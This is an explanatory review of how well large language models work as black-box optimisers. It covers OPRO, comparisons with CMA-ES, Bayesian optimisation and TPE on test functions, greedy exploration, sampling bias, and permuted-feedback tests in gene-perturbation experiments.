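# Language models as optimisers: how well they search for better designs from scored examples

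## What does it mean to use a language model as an optimiser?

Optimisation is the search for the input that gives a function its best value, such as the wing shape with the least drag or the learning rate that yields the most accurate neural network. A large language model is a neural network that has learnt from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. To use one as an optimiser, someone lists attempted solutions and their scores in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks for a better solution. A program then scores the model's reply, adds the reply and its score to the list, and prompts the model again.

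For decades, specialised algorithms have used scored examples to search for better designs. To judge how well a language model does this, we need to understand what the task involves and how those algorithms do it.

### The problem

Black-box optimisation is the search for the input with the best score when anyone can measure the score but nobody has a usable formula or gradient (the slope that would show which way leads uphill). Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, state it compactly. A search space X contains every allowed input. An objective f gives each input x a number f(x). The goal is an input x⋆ in X such that

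f(x⋆) ≥ f(x) for every x in X.

Each input is a design, or candidate. It may be a pair of real numbers, a mixture of numbers and categories, or a structured design. A structured design, such as a molecule, a protein sequence or a program, is made of discrete parts that must fit together under rules. A proposal is an invalid design if it breaks a rule of the space or if nobody can evaluate it.

After t − 1 evaluations the optimiser has a history of scored designs,

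Hₜ₋₁ = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)}, where yᵢ = f(xᵢ).

The optimiser picks a design xₜ, receives its score yₜ, adds the pair to the history and repeats until it has used up the evaluation budget B, the number of designs it may score in one search. Budgets are small because each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. A common use is tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model, where each evaluation is a whole training run. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that takes more than two hours to train on a small dataset on a rented cloud machine. Fifty evaluations one after another would take over four days.

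Regret after t evaluations is the optimum score, f(x⋆), minus the best score found so far. It can be calculated exactly on a test function whose optimum is known. On a real problem f(x⋆) is unknown, so researchers compare the best scores that different methods reach. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) insists that any measure of performance account for both the number of evaluations and the value achieved, and this applies in both cases. Many papers minimise an error instead of maximising a score, which changes only the sign.

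### How classical algorithms choose the next design

Every method has to divide a limited number of tests between exploitation, which means testing designs close to the best ones known, and exploration, which means testing designs in regions where little is known. The standard algorithms differ mainly in how they divide those tests.

Random search ignores the history. It draws every design from one fixed distribution, usually uniform over the space, and keeps the best. If a share p of draws lands in a region of good designs, K draws hit that region at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Franceschi and colleagues describe a case in which only three hyperparameters matter and a good design needs each of them in the right half of its range. Then p = 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of success, however many unimportant hyperparameters there are. With ten important ones, the same chance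 requires about 3,070 draws. Random search can therefore do well on some problems that look complicated, and an optimiser that cannot beat it at the same budget has gained nothing from using the scores.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs and makes new ones from it. Selection picks the better-scoring designs as parents, crossover combines parts of two or more parents into a new design, and mutation makes a small random change, such as adding noise to a number. Many versions also keep the best designs unchanged. Crossover and mutation must suit the kind of design. Swapping coordinates between two lists of numbers is easy, but a delivery route spliced from two others may visit one town twice and miss another. *Large Language Models as Evolutionary Optimizers* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how specialists tailor these steps to each problem, sometimes adding a step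 to repair new designs that break the rules.

Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation to reduce the number of evaluations needed. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical model of the objective that is quick to compute, to the designs scored so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby designs have similar scores and gives each untested design a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) explains that the uncertainty is zero at designs already scored without noise and grows away from them. An acquisition function, such as μ(x) + κσ(x), combines the prediction and uncertainty into one number, and the algorithm tests the design that maximises it. With κ = 2, a design with a predicted score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.01 gets 0.82, while one with a predicted score of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.10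 gets 0.95, so the algorithm tests the second despite its lower predicted score. The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best score so far. According to Frazier, the method is best suited to continuous spaces with fewer than 20 dimensions and searches of up to a few hundred evaluations.

The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) is a variant that models where good and bad designs lie instead of modelling the score itself. After some random designs, the algorithm sorts the history by score and splits off the best fraction. With 40 designs and a fraction of 15%, the good group has 6 designs and the bad group has 34. TPE estimates a probability density for each group, draws a batch of candidates from the good group's density, and evaluates the one with the highest ratio of good density to bad density. The "tree" in the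 name refers to settings that exist only under certain conditions, such as the dropout rate of the third layer in a network that may have only two. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023), which sets out these steps, describes TPE as exploitative, meaning that it tends to search locally.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works on vectors of real numbers. It samples a batch of designs from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud defined by its centre, overall width and shape. It ranks the batch by score and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better designs, often the top half, with more weight on the best. It also adjusts the width and stretches the cloud along directions in which good designs lay. If the objective has a long narrow ridge, the cloud gradually lines up with it.

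None of these procedures uses a variable's name. They treat "learning rate" as one more coordinate, and what engineers have written about sensible learning rates affects the search only if a person builds it in by hand, for example by limiting the range of values allowed. A language model can take the name and description as input along with the numbers.

### The loop of optimisation by prompting

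*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the best-known procedure, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). For numerical problems, it works as follows.

1. A person describes the task in ordinary language: what to minimise or maximise, which constraints hold, and in what form to give the answer.
2. A program scores a few starting designs, five random ones in the two-variable experiments, and writes them into the prompt with their scores, the worst first and the best last.
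3. The program sends this prompt to the model eight times. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the replies differ, and they yield up to eight new designs.
4. The program evaluates the new designs.
5. It adds them to the history, writes the best 20 scored designs into a fresh prompt and returns to step 3. The search ends when the model finds no further improvement or the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

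Yang and colleagues control exploration through the sampling temperature rather than a formula. The temperature sets how random the model's output is, and the higher it is, the larger the changes the model tends to make to known solutions.

One round is short enough to work by hand. Take the function

f(w, b) = (w − 12)² + 3(b − 16)²,

which has its minimum, 0, at w = 12 and b = 16. The formula stays out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues leave it out of theirs because a model that sees the formula can often calculate the answer directly, with no search at all. Suppose the five starting pairs are those below. The prompt, in wording condensed from OPRO's template, is then:

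```
Help minimise a function of two inputs, w and b.
Pairs tried so far, worst first (lower values are better):

w=18, b=11    value 111
w=19, b=14    value  61
w=11, b=20    value  49
w=14, b=13    value  31
w=15, b=18    value  21

Propose a pair that is not on the list and whose value
would be lower than every value shown. Write no code.
Finish with the pair in square brackets.
```

The two best pairs have similar values of w, and their values of b lie on either side of 16, so a reasonable guess falls between them. Suppose that of the eight replies four propose (14, 16), three propose (14, 17) and one proposes (13, 19). That makes three new designs, and the program evaluates each once:

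- f(14, 16) = 4 + 0 = 4
- f(14, 17) = 4 + 3 = 7
- f(13, 19) = 1 + 27 = 28

This round lowered the best value from 21 to 4. Because the minimum is 0, these values are also the regrets before and after the round. The search has now used eight evaluations, five at the start and three in this round. The repeated proposals used model calls but no evaluations. The next prompt lists eight pairs and ends with (14, 16) and its value of 4.

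### Updated parameters and updated context

CMA-ES would instead use the same five starting pairs to update a sampling distribution. With standard weights of two thirds and one third on the best two pairs, it would move the distribution's centre to about (14.7, 16.3). It would also adjust the distribution's width and shape, then discard the pairs, because the distribution's parameters would now contain everything it needs from them.

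Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, turn this difference into a formal contrast. They write θ for a method's parameters and c for its context, meaning the past designs and the feedback on them. A classical method, in their account, keeps no separate context:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), then θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).

The function q produces the next design, and the rule U folds the new score into the parameters. For a prompted language model the parameters are the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout the search, and only the context changes:

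xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), then cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).

Here π is the surrounding program, which in OPRO sorts the history and keeps the best 20 entries. Redko and colleagues call the fixed weights the model's prior knowledge, because they hold what the model learned in training, before it received any scores. They argue that new scores change the model's input but cannot change how the model interprets it.

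The contrast fits CMA-ES well and Bayesian optimisation less well. Frazier's version of Bayesian optimisation recomputes its predictions from all the data every round, and TPE re-sorts the whole history and rebuilds both densities. A Gaussian process with fixed settings is an unchanging formula applied to a growing list of scored designs, which is close to how Redko and colleagues describe the language model. Keeping the history as data is therefore not a defect, but the formulas differ. In a Gaussian process, Bayes' rule fixes how far each score moves each prediction, and anyone can inspect the calculation. A language model responds in whatever way its training has produced, and no theorem guarantees that the response is sensible.

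Fixed weights do not rule out adaptation either. A fixed function can give different outputs for different histories, and language models do change their behaviour in response to examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Yang and colleagues describe histories that went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5); of the models they tried, GPT-4 was the most likely to propose (8, 4) next. Redko and colleagues themselves cite the Evolution Transformer, a network trained to carry out the updates of an evolution strategy through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier parts of its input. This network runs a real update rule with frozen weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether a general-purpose language model has learned anything comparable, because it cannot be determined from the equations.

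One practical weakness of using a language model as an optimiser is that it can't use information that has dropped out of its context. OPRO keeps only the 20 best designs in its history, so the model loses the evidence that worse designs give about where not to look. TPE uses such designs to build half of its decision rule.

### The roles a language model can play

In OPRO, the model proposes designs. The simplest way to do this is direct prompting, where the model uses no tools. It receives the task and the earlier designs with their scores, and its answer becomes the next design.

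A model can also predict the score of an untested design from the history, while a separate rule chooses which design to test next. The model then takes the place of the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, so its calibration (how closely its confidence in a design matches how good the design turns out to be) is important.

Liu and colleagues use the model to vary existing designs within a genetic algorithm that maintains a population of N designs. In each generation, the prompt describes the problem, lists designs from the population with their scores, and includes instructions to select parents, cross them over and mutate the results until there are N offspring. The program scores the offspring and keeps the best N designs from the population and offspring combined. If 20 generations pass without a new best design, it raises the model's temperature by 0.1 to encourage exploration. The prompt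 does not specify how to cross two designs, such as routes, so the model has to supply the operator that a specialist would otherwise have written. The same program can therefore be used for a new kind of design by changing the problem description.

In all these arrangements, a fixed program decides when to call the model and what to do with the answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from agentic optimisation, in which the model directs the search. Before submitting each design, the agent may analyse the history, run code or consult a classical optimiser, in any order. In their tests, only evaluations of the objective count towards the budget, so an agent can do a lot of computation between designs. A search is a hybrid if a language model and a classical optimiser share the choice of designs, whichever makes the final decision.

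### What a general optimiser would have to do

A general optimiser would search well across unrelated spaces without prior knowledge of each. The classical algorithms don't transfer easily between spaces. CMA-ES needs vectors of real numbers, a genetic algorithm needs new operators for each kind of design, and a Gaussian process needs a sensible measure of similarity between designs. A language model accepts anything that can be written as text, so it can at least attempt every problem. Chen and colleagues therefore test models on mathematical functions, hyperparameters, database settings, chip layouts and molecules under a single set of rules.

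High scores on all five would not show that the second condition is met, because engineers and chemists have published a great deal about four of them, and a model may recall good designs instead of finding them. Redko and colleagues remove that help in their function tests by not telling the model which function it is optimising. The model sees only the bounds of the space and its own earlier attempts with their scores. A strong case for generality would combine the two approaches by testing a model on many kinds of space while withholding information that identifies the problem. The model would need to achieve lower regret than random search and regret comparable to that of the best specialised method at the same budget.

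Every optimiser knows or assumes something about its problem, so requiring a language model to start with no knowledge would be too strict. A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs have similar scores, and Hansen notes that knowledge of a problem may enter through how someone composes the objective and encodes the designs. A fair test gives the language model no more information about the task than the other optimisers get, and uses problems whose answers are unlikely to be in its training data.

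## How well does prompting alone search a numerical space?

In 2023, direct prompting could solve small numerical problems, but its results worsened quickly as the problems grew. Yang and colleagues tested OPRO on fitting a straight line, planning a route and wording an instruction. Their models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's text-bison, which newer systems have since replaced.

### OPRO's experiments

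In the line-fitting task, a program chose a slope w and an intercept b, generated 50 noisy points from that line, and scored each proposed pair by its error on those points. The search started from five random pairs with both values between 10 and 20. When the true pair was (15, 14), inside that region, GPT-4 found it in 4 rounds on average, after trying 17 different pairs. When the true pair was (36, −1), outside it, GPT-4 needed 50 rounds and 116 pairs. The error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of w and b, so a model can find the minimum by repeatedly moving in a direction that reduces the error. Yang and colleagues compared these counts with exhaustive search, which is a weak baseline for such a function.

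The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. Yang and colleagues drew five random maps at each of four sizes and measured how much longer the best routes from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-bison were than the shortest one. With 10 points, all three models found the shortest route on every map. With 20, GPT-4 found it on two of the five maps, and its routes were 1.4% too long on average. With 50, no model found it on any map. GPT-4's routes were 11% too long, GPT-3.5's 133% and text-bison's 220%. Farthest insertion, a simple hand-written rule that adds one point to the route at a time, gave routes 0.2% too long at 20 points and 9.8% too long at 50.

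OPRO's most useful results came when the design was a sentence. It searched for an instruction that would help a model answer school maths problems, and scored each one by the share of a small training sample that the model got right. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% on the test set with "Let's think step by step", an instruction from earlier research, and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which OPRO found. Instructions with similar meanings could score very differently. "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, and a sentence that combined it with "Let's think step by step" gave only 49.4%. OPRO still found a better instruction, but it was searching text, which is also what the model was trained on.

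Yang and colleagues reported two limits of OPRO on numerical problems. The description of a large problem does not fit into the prompt, and on a bumpy objective the model may fail to find a direction of improvement, so the search gets stuck halfway. They also said they did not design OPRO to beat specialised solvers.

### Fifty evaluations on unknown functions

Redko and colleagues tested bumpier objectives and gave classical algorithms the same budget. They used four sets of problems, in all of which lower scores are better:

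- 100 synthetic functions of two variables, each the absolute value of a random mixture of powers, sines and cosines.
- 100 physical problems, also with two variables. A program picks hidden settings for a spring, a pendulum, an alternating current, a damped oscillator or an electrical circuit, and computes the system's behaviour at 20 moments. The score is the error between that behaviour and the behaviour under the proposed settings.
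- 48 two-variable problems from BBOB, a standard collection of test functions for optimisers.
- 48 five-variable problems from the same collection.

Every method had 50 evaluations per problem. The language models were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all of which have weights that anyone can download. In direct prompting, each model proposed one design at a time.

Redko and colleagues compared prompting alone with CMA-ES and two other methods, Centaur and a tree search. In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes designs, the language model may override them, and CMA-ES learns from the result. The tree search arranges past designs in a tree and picks a branch that is either promising or little explored. It then shows the model only the designs along that branch and asks for several new ones at once.

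The table counts the problems on which direct prompting or the other method reached the lower value, averaged over the three models.

| Problems | Prompting vs CMA-ES | Prompting vs Centaur | Prompting vs tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 |
| 100 physical systems | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 |
| 48 standard functions, 2 variables | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 |
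| 48 standard functions, 5 variables | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 |

Prompting easily beat CMA-ES on the synthetic functions, roughly tied with it on the two-variable standard functions, and lost to it on the other two sets. These results count wins and ignore margins. Having so few evaluations also puts CMA-ES at a disadvantage. With its usual batch of six designs in two dimensions, it updates its distribution only about eight times, so losing to it at this budget is a real weakness of prompting.

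The weakness persisted in a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its win–loss record against CMA-ES was 40–60 on the physical problems and 16–32 on the five-variable functions. When Redko and colleagues doubled the budget to 100 evaluations on the five-variable functions, gpt-oss-120b's record against CMA-ES fell from 11–37 to 9–39, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 12–36 to 5–43.

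### What greedy search looks like

Redko and colleagues call the prompted models greedy, meaning they keep testing designs close to the best one found so far. The researchers measure this in two ways.

Coverage shows how much of the space a search has reached. Take the average position of the first k designs and the distance r from there to the farthest of them. Coverage is then

volume of a ball of radius r ÷ volume of the search space.

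In a square with sides of length 1, designs that reach at most 0.2 from their centre give a coverage of π × 0.2², or about 12.6%.

Normalised trajectory length, L, shows how straight the path was:

L = distance from the first design to the last ÷ total length of all the steps between them.

A search that moves 3 units east and then 4 units north travels 7 units and ends 5 units from its start, so L, the ratio of final distance to distance travelled, is 5/7, or about 0.71. A straight search has L = 1, and a random walk of 50 designs has L of about 0.14.

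On the four sets of problems, average coverage was between 20% and 35% for the language models and between 37% and 71% for CMA-ES. Average L was between 0.53 and 0.68 for the models and between 0.11 and 0.18 for CMA-ES. A typical prompted search therefore moved in small steps in roughly one direction and covered a small part of the space. On the physical problems, the models reached their best value at evaluation 46 of 50 on average, so many were still moving this way when the budget ran out.

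Coverage can mislead on its own, because one distant design enlarges the whole ball. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% of the space on the synthetic functions, compared with 45% for CMA-ES, but its L of 0.53 still indicated a fairly straight path. High coverage also doesn't guarantee good results. The tree search covered 79% to 96% of the space but did worse on average than plain prompting in every set, because it used its budget to explore and seldom refined what it found. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to the settings they chose for the tree search.

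### Why greed wins on some landscapes

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 100, the score to minimise is 10 + |x − 70|, and the starting designs are 10, 40 and 90, which score 70, 40 and 30. A greedy rule starts from 90 and moves 5 units at a time towards lower scores. It tests 85, 80, 75 and 70, which score 25, 20, 15 and 10. It reaches the optimum after seven evaluations, including the three starting designs.

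If the same function also had a narrow pit, where the score drops below 10 between x = 20 and x = 30 and reaches 0 at x = 25, the three starting scores would stay the same. The greedy rule would therefore take the same steps and settle at 70, with a regret of 10, and none of the scores it had collected would indicate that the pit exists. Each random draw has a 10% chance of landing in the pit, so 22 draws give random search a 90% chance of finding it. A method that puts enough weight on uncertainty would also find it. For example, one that always tested the middle of the widest gap between designs would try 65 first and then 25, the bottom of the pit.

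The synthetic functions of Redko and colleagues are easy for a greedy search. Each is the absolute value of a formula F, so it cannot fall below 0. If F is positive in one part of the square and negative in another, the function equals 0 along a curve between them, and downhill paths from many starting points end on that curve. In the physical problems, generally only the hidden settings fit the target exactly. An alternating current with slightly the wrong frequency drifts out of step with the target, so moving the frequency closer to the correct value may not lower the error until the frequency is almost right.

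Redko and colleagues tested whether the models were greedy only because nobody had asked them to search differently. They scored ten random designs, showed them to each model and asked for five more. A second version of the prompt added the line "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" With or without that line, all three models proposed designs next to the best of the ten and continued in short steps, and their written reasoning described something like following a gradient. The test function was a sphere, a plain round bowl, where it is sensible to search near the best design. The experiment therefore shows that the models search greedily, but not how much this harms their results, and adding a single line is a weak attempt to change how they search.

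Prompted models can also do badly on a bowl. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested a language model on a shifted ellipsoid, a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others and whose lowest point has been moved from its usual place. Over five runs with different random seeds, the model did better than random search but substantially worse than TPE at the same budget. A hybrid of the model and TPE had the best average, though results for both the model and the hybrid varied widely from run to run. Because an ellipsoid has only one basin, badly chosen directions or step lengths are a more likely explanation for the model's loss to TPE than a lack of exploration.

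Other results on standard functions are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.460 for direct prompting (higher is better), compared with 0.216 for random search, 0.481 for TPE and 0.484 for CMA-ES.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Stronger models have since changed the result, at least under one condition. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, gave three Anthropic models 120 evaluations on each of five well-known test functions with two to six variables. Because a model may remember where the optima of these functions lie, they also made disguised versions by shuffling the order of the variables, reversing some axes, stretching each axis unevenly and rescaling the scores.

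They prompted each model in two ways. In the single-turn version, every request was a fresh prompt containing the past designs and scores, as in OPRO. In the multi-turn version, the search was one long conversation, so the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. They compared both with Bayesian optimisation using a Gaussian process and expected improvement. The table gives the average regret (lower is better) over five runs on the disguised functions, with one design per round.

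| Function (variables) | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | Opus 5, single-turn | Opus 5, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | 0.45 | 0.0012 | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | 1.27 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 0.024 |
| Ackley (5) | 18.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 0.35 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 39.4 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 |

With fresh prompts, Opus 5 lost to Bayesian optimisation on all five functions and did worse than random search on Hartmann-3. In a continuing conversation, it had lower average regret than Bayesian optimisation on all five, although the runs on Hartmann-6 varied too much for a firm ranking. The improvement is recent. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 (February) and Opus 4.8 (May), each lost to Bayesian optimisation on four of the five functions even in a continuing conversation.

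Redko and colleagues used fresh prompts, so their results may understate what a strong model can do when it keeps its own notes. But Opus 5's success is fragile. When it had to propose four designs per round, with the same 120 evaluations in total, Bayesian optimisation had lower regret on three of the five disguised functions. The models' reasoning also shows that they sometimes identified the simpler disguised functions from their shape. On the undisguised Ackley and Rastrigin functions, Opus 5 recognised the function and hit the optimum exactly, so those results are weak evidence of how well it searches.

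### Numbers as text

One proposed explanation for poor numerical search is that language models read and write text, including numbers, in chunks called tokens. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) gives the example of −32.7914, which a common scheme splits into five tokens: the minus sign, 32, the decimal point, 791 and 4. Under this scheme, 0.4999 and 0.5000 differ in every token after the decimal point, although they are almost equal.

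*Tokenization counts* (2024) showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have trouble with numerical reasoning, such as arithmetic, because they split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Training may add to the difficulty. *MoMaTune* (2026) notes that changing one digit changes exactly one token, so the standard training penalty for a wrong digit is the same whether that digit makes up 23.4% of the value or 0.0234%. *Exploring the True Potential* (2024) varied the number of decimal places in optimisation prompts and recommended using few, partly because extra digits add tokens and cost.

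The claim that tokenisation limits search is a conjecture for current models, and the results of Hu and colleagues count against its strong form. Opus 5 came within about a millionth of the best score on two disguised functions. Near a smooth optimum, the gap to the best score shrinks with the square of the distance from the optimum, so getting that close takes roughly three correct decimal places in each variable. The model can therefore make fine numerical adjustments despite tokenisation.

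### Biased sampling

CMA-ES and TPE draw random numbers in every round. A prompted model without tools has no random-number generator, so its proposals vary only because software picks each token with some randomness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a number from a stated distribution in 1,024 separate calls. The answers clustered on certain numbers, such as 7 and 42. Gemini 3.0 Pro and smaller models failed statistical tests for both uniform and normal distributions by enormous margins. Changing the temperature, which is how OPRO controls exploration, did not fix this in the models they tested. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports the same failure in generated exam questions, where the position of the correct answer is far from random.

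Much of the bias seems to arise in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. For a random digit from 0 to 9, the post-trained model OLMo3-7B-Think assigns a 69% probability to 3. Its base model, which has had no post-training, assigns no digit more than 14%.

That result weakens a guess by Redko and colleagues, who speculate that models search greedily because training rewards them for predicting the single most likely next token. Base models are trained mainly in that way, yet they are the less biased ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because picking a random digit is very different from choosing a design. It is also unknown whether better sampling would improve search. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random seed in the prompt into a number from the right distribution, so a program could easily provide the missing randomness.

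### Exploration in bandit tasks

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest test of exploration. The player repeatedly chooses among a few options, often described as buttons, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player learns about a button only by pressing it, so one who gives up on the best button after some early bad luck may never find out that it was the best.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had language models choose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early in more than 60% of the 500-round runs and never returned to it. Only one of the dozens of combinations of model, prompt and temperature they tried explored well. It used GPT-4, included a hint to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and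 replaced the raw history with each button's average payout. The same combination failed when it used the raw history instead.

The models might fail because they misread a long history, rather than because they explore too little. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no exploration. The model sees a finished history and has to name the button with the highest average payout. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the history grew, which partly explains their failure in the full game. GPT-5-mini answered every case correctly, so newer models have overcome this problem in its simplest form.

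The weakness returns when the problem is more complex. Harris and Slivkins also tested a version in which the best choice depends on several numbers that change each round, and models did worse as the number of variables, options and past rounds grew. GPT-5.2 also did worse than a simple linear regression on a text-based version with a non-linear rule, even though the regression chose correctly only about 70% of the time.

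Model size also affects exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters, explored too little, while Qwen3-14B behaved much like a model twice its size. Its main finding is that the meaning of the options' names also biases which options a model explores.

### The pull of designs already in the prompt

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a causal test of greedy search in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets of chemical and biological experiments. The designs are combinations of choices, such as a solvent, a base and a temperature, but the models behaved similarly to models searching a continuous space. Their proposals stayed closer to past designs than those of any statistical method tested, except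 one that changes a single part of the best design at random.

The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their chosen designs were. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration, much as the line about Bayesian optimisation made no difference in the test by Redko and colleagues. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but fail because they anchor on the designs in the prompt.

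To test this, they gave the models a statistical tool that fits a surrogate to the data, and then removed the list of past designs from the prompt. The models now chose designs about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by drawing a random plausible version of the objective and picking its best design. The models' stated intentions also matched their choices more closely. The test does not fully isolate the models' own exploration, because a model that cannot see the data has to rely on the tool, which then does some of the exploring. More exploration also did not reliably produce better designs. Performance rose on some datasets and fell on others, with no clear difference overall.

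A longer context harmed exploration in this experiment, but a continuing conversation greatly improved Opus 5's results in the work of Hu and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because a list of past designs gives a model points to imitate, while a conversation also keeps its earlier estimates and plans. Opus 5 is also newer than the models Akke and colleagues tested, which may account for part of the difference.

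## Does the model use the scores it is shown?

A language model trained on thousands of papers about cell division will name important genes whether or not its prompt includes the last batch's scores. Good designs alone therefore don't show that a model has learned anything from those scores.

### The permuted-feedback test

In a permuted-feedback test, researchers check whether a model uses the scores by shuffling them among the designs before writing the history into the prompt. The prompt still contains the same designs and the same set of scores, but each score now belongs to a random design. Unlike deleting the scores, shuffling preserves the prompt's length, format and share of good results. If the search changes, the cause must be the changed pairing of scores and designs.

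In the worked example of OPRO, the best of the five pairs were (15, 18) and (14, 13), with values of 21 and 31, and a sensible next guess was (14, 16). Suppose the values are shuffled so that (18, 11) gets 21, (19, 14) gets 31 and (15, 18) gets the worst value, 111. An optimiser that follows the scores will now look near (18, 11) and (19, 14), say at (18, 12), where the true value is 84, compared with 4 at (14, 16). An optimiser that ignores the scores will propose the same pair as it did before the shuffle.

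Shuffling can therefore affect both the next proposal and the final result, and an experiment may measure either one.

| Next proposals after shuffling | Final result after shuffling | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The scores have no effect on the search |
| Different | Same | The model reacts to the scores, but its reaction does not help |
| Different | Worse | True scores help the search, or false scores mislead it |

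Both measurements need a control. A model's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, so a change in the proposal can be attributed to the scores only if it is larger than the variation between repeated calls. If the final result gets worse with false scores, another search with no scores shows whether the true scores helped or the false ones did harm.

### Shuffled results in gene experiments

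The best-known use of the test is in gene-perturbation experiments, in which biologists switch off one gene at a time and measure the effect on the cell. A gene is a hit if the effect passes a threshold. Human cells have more than 18,000 candidate genes, so a laboratory that can test only a few hundred has to choose them well. In *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a language model chose each batch after seeing all earlier results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation across six datasets.

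Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether that success depended at all on the earlier results. They ran the agent without tools for five rounds of 128 genes, looking up each outcome in data from completed experiments. In the control runs, they shuffled the measurements and the hit labels. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs on each of five datasets.

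| Model and feedback | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, true | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
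| Qwen-2-7B, shuffled | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 30.0 |
| Random choice | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 30.3 |

All three models did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found far more hits than random choice, so it had useful prior knowledge, but seeing the outcomes of its own experiments did not visibly improve its choices. Qwen-2-7B did no better than random choice even with true results. Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models fail to design experiments from the history in their prompt.

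Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a classical method could learn more from the same history. Linear UCB, a bandit algorithm, assumes that a gene's score is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the gene. It estimates the weights from past results, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each gene's predicted score, and picks the genes with the highest totals. The researchers ran Linear UCB and a Gaussian process on embeddings, the lists of numbers that Llama or Qwen uses internally to represent each gene, so that the classical methods had the same information about the genes as the model.

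The better of the two classical methods beat the Llama agent on four datasets and the Qwen agent on all five. On IL2, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits and the Llama agent found 39.4. But the Gaussian process was worse than random choice on the other four datasets, so a laboratory would have needed to know in advance which method to use. Linear UCB with Llama's embeddings beat random choice on all five datasets, which shows that five rounds of results contained useful information.

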